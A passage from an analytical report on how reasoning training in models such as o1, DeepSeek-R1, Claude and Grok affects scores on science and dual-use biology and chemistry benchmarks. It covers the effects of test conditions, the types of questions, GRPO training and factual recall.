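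Smaller models may have gained more. AVID, a public database of AI flaws and evaluations, lists a score of 76.7% for GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model. o3-mini scored 86%, about 9 points higher. However, the two results come from different versions of the questions and different testing software, and o3-mini may have started from a better base model. A larger gain for small models is plausible because they can recall fewer of the answers, which leaves more questions where checking each option against related facts could help.

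The main evidence for chemistry comes from xAI. Grok 4 scored 83% through the API and 85% on the website, compared with a human baseline of 43%. These scores show that Grok 4 knew a lot of the relevant chemistry, but without a score for an earlier xAI model, we can't tell whether reasoning training contributed.

A benchmark average also gives equal weight to questions that nearly every model now answers correctly. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the easy questions from the hard ones with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They found that many tasks in benchmarks of potentially dangerous biology no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. A model's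 total WMDP score could therefore rise by one point while its score on the few hard questions rises by more.

A high score on any of these tests does not prove that a model is dangerous. xAI warns that its results measure knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, and "not necessarily increased risk". The *Beam* report treats the virology test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. OpenAI judged in its o3-mini card that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. Anthropic was less certain. The experts it consulted generally considered such skills important, but some thought the barrier might be overstated.

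### How much the test conditions matter

Grok 4 scored 11 points higher on the virology test on xAI's website than through xAI's programming interface. If xAI used about 107 text-only questions, the standard error of that difference is between 4 and 5 points, so chance could explain the gap but probably doesn't. xAI removed the safeguards for both tests and does not explain the gap. The website version may have had a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or access to web search. The gap between these two versions, both sold as Grok 4, is more than half the size of o1's gain over GPT-4o.

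Safety training can also raise or lower scores. Deep research with browsing scored 62% on virology before its final safety training and 55% after it. The two versions went through different post-training procedures, so refusals may not explain the whole drop. On written-answer ProtocolQA, o3-mini's score rose from 18% to 23% after safety training. The lower score matches that of GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, and the higher one is close to o1's, so o3-mini appears to beat GPT-4.5 only in the version tested after safety training.

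Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions in its molecular biology test but had the highest score on those it answered. Counting refusals as errors understates what such a model knows, while excluding them gives a score on a different and possibly easier set of questions. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the virology test, so this problem does not affect its score of 52.0%.

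Scores can also shift during development. Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 10 points lower than Grok 4 on BioLP-Bench, though its virology score hardly changed. Neither company switched from a non-reasoning to a reasoning model between these tests.

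*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts the reports on o3 and Claude 4 among the most detailed of spring 2025. Even with more detail, the scores could support claims only about whole releases, because the model, its training data, its tools and often the prompts change at the same time. o1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at virology questions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not clearly better than its predecessor.

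The lack of a large gain at Anthropic is more informative about causes than the large gain at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning and extended thinking, as Anthropic used them in early 2025, were not enough to raise the virology score much, unless some other change in the new model canceled their effect. The cause of o1's 18-point gain is less clear, because any of several changes could have produced it.

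xAI was in a position to run a cleaner test. It offers Grok 4.1 in two configurations, one that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly, and it published refusal and honesty scores for both. For biology and chemistry, it reported only the configuration that reasons.

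## What the questions demand: recall, calculation or several steps of inference

On GPQA, o1 gained far more in physics than in biology, and on WMDP reasoning models gained almost nothing. One hypothesis that would explain both results is that practice on mathematics mainly makes models better at deriving answers from facts, by a calculation or a series of inferences. Scores should then rise most on questions that need a derivation and least on questions that need only a fact, which a model can either recall or not.

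A toy calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model knows the necessary facts for 80% of questions and gets each step of a derivation right 90% of the time. It will answer 72% of one-step questions correctly (0.8 × 0.9), but only 43% of six-step questions (0.8 × 0.9⁶). If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the scores rise to 78% and 71%, gains of 6 and 28 points. Neither score can pass 80% unless the model also learns more facts.

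The hypothesis therefore predicts the largest gains in physics, where a graduate-level problem usually takes several lines of algebra. Chemistry should come next because it mixes problems that take many steps, such as working out the product of a long synthesis, with questions of fact, such as the boiling point of a solvent. Biology has more factual questions and should gain less, and the quiz-like WMDP should gain least.

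o1's subject scores on GPQA follow this order, although the biology score rests on 19 questions. The flat WMDP scores fit too. *SuperGPQA* does not fit, because R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 there was about as large in biology as in physics and chemistry. But a subject is only a rough guide to what a question demands: a biology exam can contain probability problems, and a physics exam can ask for a definition. A proper test of the hypothesis has to sort the questions one by one.

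### Two invented questions

Consider a question in genetics. A recessive disease affects 1 in 2,500 people in a large population that mates at random. A healthy woman has healthy parents and a brother with the disease. She has a child with a healthy, unrelated man. What is the chance that the child has the disease?

The brother has the disease, so both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene. A child of two carriers inherits no faulty copy with probability 1/4, one copy with probability 1/2, and two copies, which cause the disease, with probability 1/4. The woman is healthy, which rules out two copies, so she is a carrier with probability 2/3. The share of faulty copies in the population is √(1/2,500), or 1/50. Carriers therefore make up 2 × 1/50 × 49/50 of the population, or 98 people in 2,500, and healthy people make up 2,499 in 2,500. The healthy man is a carrier with probability 98/2,499,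 or 2/51. If both are carriers, their child has the disease with probability 1/4, so the answer is 2/3 × 2/51 × 1/4 = 1/153.

Introductory textbooks contain every fact used in this derivation. A model that answers at once must do the whole calculation before it writes its first token. With a chain of thought, it can write down 2/3 and 2/51 and use them later. It may also catch mistakes. An easy one is to forget that the woman is healthy, which changes 2/3 to 1/2 and gives a final answer of 1/204.

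Some questions need only a fact, such as which human chromosome carries the gene for the beta chain of hemoglobin. The answer, chromosome 11, doesn't follow from any law of genetics, so a model that never learned it cannot work it out, however long it thinks. But a model may have learned the fact and still fail to recall it. Writing down related facts might then help, such as that the gene for the alpha chain is on chromosome 16, or that the insulin gene is on the same chromosome as the beta chain gene. In a multiple-choice test, recalling where the alpha chain gene is would also let the model rule out chromosome 16, a tempting wrong option.

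### Sorting real questions

A crude way to sort questions is by whether an equals sign appears in the question or in the model's response. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) did this for MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, and compared direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought. Questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the improvement from chain of thought.

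Sprague and colleagues reviewed the existing research on chain-of-thought reasoning in a paper published the same month o1-preview was released. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, a chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics (a category that included physics) and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In further experiments on mathematics and logic, they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that the chain of thought mainly helped with carrying it out.

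These results support the hypothesis, but they come from ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step. Sprague and colleagues suggested that models with more training in chains of thought might benefit on a wider range of tasks.

Expert judgment divides the questions more finely. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from about 2,450 medical questions that experts had labeled as testing either knowledge or reasoning. They trained a small language model, PubMedBERT, to predict the label. On 100 held-out questions, the model agreed with the original labels 81% of the time and a medical expert agreed with them 79% of the time, so the model did about as well as the ambiguity of the task allows. On another 100 questions, drawn from other benchmarks, the model agreed with the expert 85% of the time.

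The team then sorted 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks, of which only 32.8% were reasoning-heavy. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on the knowledge-heavy questions and 58.5% on the reasoning-heavy ones. R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%. Both reasoning models beat GPT-4o by about two and a half times as many points on reasoning-heavy questions as on knowledge-heavy ones. GPT-4o had more room to improve on the reasoning-heavy questions, but that does not explain the whole difference, because o4-mini made 25% fewer errors than GPT-4o on those questions and only 15% fewer on the knowledge-heavy ones.

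Experiments on a single small model gave the opposite result. When Thapa and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to think step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions and by 4.7 on reasoning-heavy ones. They later fine-tuned the model on worked medical solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard, reasoning-heavy medical questions. The reinforcement learning added 3.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 1.9 on reasoning-heavy ones. These comparisons are better evidence about causes than the one between GPT-4o and o4-mini, because each changes only one thing. However, they don't test transfer from mathematics, since the model practiced on medical questions.

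The classifier also seems unreliable on GPQA. The reasoning-heavy questions in its training data were mostly long descriptions of patients, and a rule based only on word count already reaches 72% accuracy. The classifier labeled 375 of 390 GPQA questions as knowledge. Thapa and colleagues describe these 390 as GPQA's biology and health questions, but GPQA has far fewer of those, so the set must include a lot of chemistry and physics. Many of those problems need several steps. The classifier probably labeled them as knowledge because they are short and mention no patient, and it might well do the same with the genetics problem above. On the 375 questions labeled as knowledge, o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 10 points, compared with 4 points on knowledge-heavy questions overall.

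### Chemistry by type of task

Test makers can avoid the sorting problem by writing each group of questions to test one skill. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) did this in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* with ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions on organic molecules. All require a short written answer, so a model cannot answer by eliminating options. Most present molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

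The table shows the percentage of correct answers. o3-mini ran at its high setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a Google model that can answer with or without thinking. Where a task has an easier and a harder version, the table gives the score on the easier one.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
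| Count the carbon atoms | 4 | 92 | 2 | 90 | 2 | 58 |
| Predict a molecule's value from seven others | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 90 |
| Find the shortest path between two atoms | 11 | 89 | 13 | 67 | 2 | 46 |
| Identify a small molecule from its spectra | 20 | 74 | 26 | 76 | 30 | 76 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 18 | 56 | 16 | 53 | 7 | 29 |
| Write the systematic name | 0 | 29 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
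| All 816 questions | 7 | 57 | 7 | 50 | 3 | 35 |

The reasoning models gained most on tasks that need the least chemistry. Counting carbon atoms mostly means counting letters. The prediction task gives made-up values for seven molecules that differ in a few attached groups, and a model can solve it as a system of equations. The reaction and naming tasks also require knowledge of reaction types and naming rules, and gains there were smaller. The spectra tasks fall in between, because a model has to know where the signals of common groups appear and then find a structure that fits all of them.

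ChemIQ exaggerates the advantage of reasoning models because Runcie and colleagues told every model to write only the answer. GPT-4o wrote 33 tokens per question on average, and o3-mini wrote about 19,000. A chat model would probably have done better if it had been free to write out its working. The marking also affected scores. R1's score rose from 24% to 50% after the researchers wrote a program to find answers it had given in the wrong format.

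The two columns for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much of such a gap can arise with the same weights. Turning on thinking raised the total from 3% to 35%. Similarly, o3-mini scored 27% at its low setting and 57% at its high one. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, these differences measure the effect of the long chain of thought, not of the training behind it.

The gap is much smaller on ChemBench, a broader chemistry test, where Runcie and colleagues cite scores of 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1. About 93% of the 2,634 questions are multiple choice, which lets a model answer by eliminating options. The topics matter too. A thousand questions concern the preferences of medicinal chemists, which nobody can derive, and another 675 concern toxicity and safety, where knowledge probably matters more than calculation. A reasoning model's advantage in chemistry can thus be 3 points or 50,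 depending on the test, and o1's 24-point gain on GPQA chemistry falls in between.

Even a calculation depends on knowledge. *QCBench* (2025), a set of quantitative chemistry problems, finds average model scores of 51% in inorganic chemistry but only 25% in analytical chemistry. It attributes the gap partly to analytical problems taking more steps and partly to training data, which may cover the principles of inorganic chemistry better. *ChemInsight* (2026) makes it possible to separate such causes by combining 203 multi-step questions with 50 single-step ones, 30 of which test only whether a model recognizes a structure. A model that fails these 30 has probably misread the molecule before starting any inference.

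### Reasoning also helps models recall facts

The hypothesis's claim about facts has weaker support, because chain of thought can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested reasoning models with and without their usual chain of thought. Using it raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 26% to 81% on competition mathematics and from 45% to 60% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory. Another open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, gained about 14 points on each test.

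Thinking cannot add facts to a model's weights, so the model had presumably already stored the facts behind its new correct answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often thinking helps models recall stored facts, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, but only 11% or 12% with thinking.

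Across the models with built-in thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. We would expect this difference if thinking mainly retrieves facts. If models were deducing or guessing the answers, it should matter less whether they had stored the facts.

One of several proposed mechanisms by which thinking helps a model recall facts is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more chances to find the fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 short factual questions, the model scored 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% with this filler.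 A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length itself mattered. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

The filler never improved accuracy as much as a real chain of thought, so the content must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written down while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with thinking turned off. Accuracy was well above that with filler of a similar length. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but succeeded after listing the first nine. The researchers call this factual priming. The notes about the alpha chain and the insulin gene could help in the same way in the hemoglobin question.

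Priming can also mislead a model. Chains of thought with at least one false fact led to a correct answer 26% of the time, compared with 41% for chains without one. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, propose that reasoning models have learned to search their stored knowledge in an orderly way. When asked what a medical billing code means, R1 recalls the chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure. On a multiple-choice test of such codes, R1 scored 78% and V3 scored 54%. When Zhang and colleagues told both models to go through the hierarchy this way, the gap fell from 24 points to 7.5, so V3 already contained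 many of the answers. Medical codes are a favorable case, however, because they follow a system and a model can partly infer the meaning of one code from its neighbors.

Zhang and colleagues point out that V3 and R1 may differ in more than reinforcement learning, so they ran a controlled experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on obscure facts that it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to produce in three attempts. The two sets covered different types of facts, so the training could not have taught the model the answers. The model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning, compared with 1% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Most of the benefit came from having the model learn from new attempts that it generated throughout training.

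Ma and Hewitt obtained a gain of about the same size with more ordinary data. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions raised GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score from 60% to 70%, and its score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 31% to 35%. They conclude that training on mathematics and code had left the model's recall underdeveloped. The chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the model often reached the right answer sooner. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies whether reinforcement learning can improve direct recall, without intermediate reasoning.

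Both training experiments rewarded correct facts, so they show that reinforcement learning can improve recall, but not that training on mathematics does so.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models and finds that, for most of them, longer thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers on recall questions. Some models invented details that supported their first guess. Turning thinking on can still bring gains because, as with the filler text, most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred or thousand tokens.

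If thinking helps with recall, the flat scores on WMDP need a different explanation from the one at the start of this section. Part of the explanation may be that WMDP provides answer options, since a model that only has to recognize the answer has less need to search its memory. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to recall a fact when a question reversed the order of the original text, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Thinking may also help less with familiar facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones. Large chat models already scored about 85% on WMDP, so they could evidently recall most of its facts without thinking. The virology test requires much more obscure knowledge, so thinking can recover more of it, which could account for some of o1's 18-point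 gain there.

A higher score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a developer added new data. On SimpleQA, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, and R1 scored higher than V3. Better recall of facts already in the training data is at least as plausible an explanation for o1's lead as new data is.

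## Comparisons that hold pretraining fixed

New pretraining data cannot explain the difference between two scores if both come from the same pretrained network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows this comparison because users can switch its long chain of thought on and off. DeepSeek trained V3, its ordinary chat model, and R1, its reasoning model, from the same base model, so their scores can be compared in the same way.

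### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic explains that a system prompt turns on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and sets the maximum number of tokens the model can use for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), turning it on gives "the very same model" more time rather than switching to a different model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2% on GPQA Diamond with extended thinking, according to Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*, and 68.0% without it, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which lacks extended thinking, scored 65.0%. About 10 of the 13 points between the two releases therefore appear only when the newer model uses extended thinking. The other 3 points are about one standard error, so without extended thinking the newer model may have been no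 better at these questions than its predecessor.

When a scoring model picked the best of 256 responses, with a thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens, the score was 84.8%, or 168 of 198 questions. The physics score was 96.5%, or 83 of 86, which leaves 85 correct answers on the 112 biology and chemistry questions, or 76%. Missing knowledge would produce such a gap between subjects even with this much computation, though faulty questions could too.

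Longer thinking brings diminishing returns. On AIME problems, Anthropic found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens would then help only about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

There is less evidence comparing the two modes on biology alone. Thinking added 4 points to the life sciences score on *SciHorizon*, and a larger thinking budget raised only one of the four LAB-Bench scores, ProtocolQA.

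Both modes use the weights produced by reinforcement learning, so the gap between them does not measure what the training added. Suppose the model would have scored 64% if Anthropic had left out the training for reasoning. That training, together with the longer answers it makes possible, would then have added 14 points, 4 of which remain when thinking is off, and the 10-point gap would understate the benefit. If the model would instead have scored 70%, the benefit would be only 8 points, and the gap would overstate it because the training would have made the model's short answers slightly worse.

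Later Claude models' scores suggest that short answers improved as well. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 4*, gives GPQA Diamond scores without extended thinking of 74.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Keenable's compilation of published results, *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months* (2026), lists Opus 4's main score as 79.6%, which Anthropic obtained with thinking on. Thinking thus added about 5 points to Opus 4's score, half as much as it added to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Practice with long solutions may have improved the newer models' short ones, but their pretraining data had probably changed too.

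### How GRPO trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's models allow a comparison between different kinds of training because they share a starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek pretrained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models trained from this base. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, without example solutions to imitate. R1, the model most people used, went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

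DeepSeek trained both with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out. This is hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO has no second network and instead compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question.

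For R1-Zero, the group had 16 attempts. Under the scoring rule from the divisor example, the scores depend only on how many attempts succeed.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

In the second row, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or 0.242. The single correct attempt scores (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = 3.87. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model a lot. A question the model always or never solves has no effect, because every reward equals the average. If a problem requires a fact the model cannot produce in any of its attempts, this method will not teach it that fact.

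Training then maximizes the average over all attempts of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D.

Here A is the attempt's score, and r is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, raising the attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which prevents sudden large changes. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy.

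DeepSeek chose settings that let the model change a lot over the whole run. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept R1-Zero close to the base model. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, it set ε to 10, so the cap on an attempt's probability applied only after an elevenfold increase. Guo and colleagues explain that a low limit would have stopped the model from learning from many of its tokens.

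R1-Zero's reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions, the model generated about 5.3 million attempts. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

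Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of computation on H800 chips, less than 4% of the 2.788 million hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four more stages and published scores for the intermediate models, which it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

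1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand chains of thought. Most of them came from R1-Zero, and people and V3 had rewritten them in a more readable style. This produced Dev1.
2. It trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This produced Dev2.
3. It fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning solutions that the model from the previous stage had written and that led to the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this stage started anew from the base model. It produced Dev3.
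4. It trained Dev3 by reinforcement learning for another 1,700 steps, adding general requests and rewards for helpfulness only in the last 400. This produced R1.

The table gives the scores in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the broad exam MMLU.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Not reported | Not reported | 64.4 | 20.1 |
| V3 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 75.9 | 24.9 |
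| R1-Zero | 75.8 | 77.9 | 68.9 | 30.3 |
| Dev1 | 66.1 | 59.0 | 74.1 | 17.8 |
| Dev2 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 28.2 |
| Dev3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 83.1 | 24.9 |
| R1 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero scored 16.7 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond, a gain of more than five standard errors, and R1 scored 12.4 points higher. All three models were pretrained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, so a large gain on graduate-level science questions is possible without new pretraining data. Any test questions that leaked into the pretraining data would have been in V3's training data too, though a long chain of thought might have helped R1 recall them.

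The full effect of reinforcement learning is unknown because there is no GPQA score for V3-Base. R1-Zero's score has to be compared with V3's instead, and V3 received a different kind of further training. Reinforcement learning added about 26 points if V3-Base would have scored 50%, but only 17 if it would have scored 59%.

Mathematics and science scores moved together through most of the training stages. Dev1's small fine-tuning set left it 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 10 points below it on GPQA. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score by 15 points and the GPQA score by about 5. We would expect this pattern if the two tests draw on a common skill, but five models are too few to establish that. The final model, R1, also departed from the pattern, scoring slightly higher than R1-Zero in mathematics but 4 points lower on GPQA.

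Guo and colleagues mark R1-Zero's GPQA score as significantly better, but a 4-point difference on 198 questions could disappear on a different set of questions. If the difference is real, making the model's reasoning more readable and its answers more helpful somewhat reduced its ability in science. R1-Zero used more tokens because DeepSeek had doubled the length limit for its responses during training to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.

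### What separates V3 from R1 besides reinforcement learning

V3's training drew partly on R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help generate V3's fine-tuning examples in mathematics, competitive programming and logic. That model's solutions were accurate but long and poorly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine its checking and reflection with a concise style, and used the best of their solutions to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek also trained V3 with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, on prompts that included mathematics and code.

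DeepSeek tested this distillation on an older model, V2.5. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. Its score on a programming test rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. DeepSeek reported no science score, so we don't know whether the same data raised V3's score on GPQA.

Because V3 was trained on solutions from R1, the gap between the two models is probably smaller than the effect of reasoning training. V3 solved 39.2% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, so it had evidently learned much of what reasoning models learn. Without R1's solutions, V3 might have scored lower on GPQA too, which would have widened R1's lead.

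Test-time compute also differs between the two models. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer and V3 up to 8,192. The lower limit probably had little effect on V3's score, because V3's training favored short answers. But R1's training led it to write long ones, so the 12.4-point gap includes any gain from the extra length. Comparing V3 with R1 cannot separate that gain from the effect of training on the quality of each reasoning step.

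Extra computation without the training does not have the same effect, at least in mathematics. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Guo and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though it requires about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used. They explain that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas R1 can notice a mistake and go back.

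### The science questions in R1's training

DeepSeek's list of R1's training data includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions for reinforcement learning, almost as many as the mathematics questions. R1 was therefore trained directly on science, although people often describe it as a model that became better at science after training on mathematics and code.

| Subject | Questions for reinforcement learning | Examples in the large fine-tuning set | Share of the fine-tuning set |
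|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | 49.1% |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 | 26.2% |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 1.3% |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 1.3% |
| General requests | 66,000 | 177,812 | 22.1% |

Chemistry made up 46.5% of the science questions and biology 30.7%, or about 10,200 and 6,800 questions. Physics accounted for 15.5%, and the rest covered other topics such as health and medicine. R1's training included about as many questions in biology and chemistry combined as in code. Each science question had four to eight options, and the reward depended only on whether the model picked the right one. GPQA uses the same format and covers the same three subjects.

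Multiple-choice questions also let a model get around the limit on learning new facts. If a model guesses at random among four options, the chance that all 16 attempts are wrong is only 0.75¹⁶, or 1%. With eight options it is 12%. At least one attempt will therefore nearly always earn a reward, and training will make the answer it chose more probable. The model can learn a fact this way, or at least learn which answer goes with the question, although training also reinforces whatever bad reasoning led to the lucky guess.

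The comparison between V3 and R1 therefore rules out new pretraining data as the cause of the gain, but it does not isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code. Either transfer from mathematics or direct practice on 17,000 biology and chemistry questions could have produced all of the 12.4 points. Separating these two causes requires experiments that train only on mathematics or code.

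Direct practice might explain why R1's gains over V3 on *SuperGPQA* were about equal in biology, chemistry and physics. Multi-step calculation should favor physics, as it seems to have done for o1, but five times as much practice in biology and chemistry as in physics would favor those two subjects. This is only a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many science questions it used for o1.

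DeepSeek probably trained R1-Zero on science questions too, but this is less certain. The description of R1-Zero's reward mentions only mathematics, code and logic. But in the data list, science is one of four kinds of reasoning problem, and only the general requests are described as an addition for R1. DeepSeek also included science when it repeated the R1-Zero procedure on a smaller base model.

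The figures for R1-Zero do not quite fit the list. It trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, but the four kinds of reasoning problem in the list add up to 80,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero, with an unknown share of science questions.

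The fine-tuning set is better evidence for transfer. Dev3 started from V3-Base, so it learned from Dev2 only through the solutions Dev2 had written. About three-quarters of the fine-tuning examples were about mathematics or code, and 1.3% were about science. Yet Dev3 scored 71.2% on GPQA, as high as Dev2 and 12 points higher than V3.

The gain may have come mostly from the 10,124 worked science solutions, at nearly 5,000 tokens each, if that is enough to teach a strong base model how to approach such questions. It may instead have come mostly from imitating long solutions in mathematics and code, which averaged over 6,000 tokens. The second explanation seems more likely, because V3 had also imitated solutions in mathematics and code, but much shorter ones. Testing a version of Dev3 trained without the science examples would have shown which explanation is right, but DeepSeek does not report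 one.

### MMLU-Pro by subject

MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects than GPQA, and a score is available for the base model. R1 scored 84.0%, compared with 75.9% for V3 and 64.4% for V3-Base. Accuracy rose in every subject between V3 and R1, with especially large gains in mathematics and physics. The subjects follow the same order in o1's GPQA scores, even though R1 was trained on far fewer physics questions than biology questions. Skill at multi-step calculation, which mathematics problems also train, would explain this pattern.

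The gains were smaller on the easier MMLU, and were again largest in science and mathematics. Guo and colleagues suspect that V3 was already close to the highest possible score in those subjects. They were surprised that R1 also improved in the social sciences and humanities, and suggest that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question.

R1-Zero's result on MMLU-Pro suggests that such scores don't measure ability alone. R1-Zero scored 17 points higher than V3 on GPQA but 7 points lower on MMLU-Pro, probably because it followed instructions badly. On a test of instruction-following, it met the requirements in only 46.6% of cases, compared with 86.1% for V3, and a correct answer in the wrong format can count as an error. Dev1's results support this explanation. It was much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and on GPQA, but it followed instructions better and scored 5 points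 higher on MMLU-Pro. Some of the 20-point rise from V3-Base to R1 may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

### Better factual recall from the same pretraining

V3-Base answered 20.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, and R1-Zero answered 30.3%. With about 4,000 questions, the standard error is less than 1 point, so chance cannot explain the increase. R1-Zero was not trained to imitate any new text after pretraining, and the mathematics, code, logic and science problems it was then trained on are very unlikely to have supplied the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. The base model must have stored many of these answers without being able to produce them when asked.

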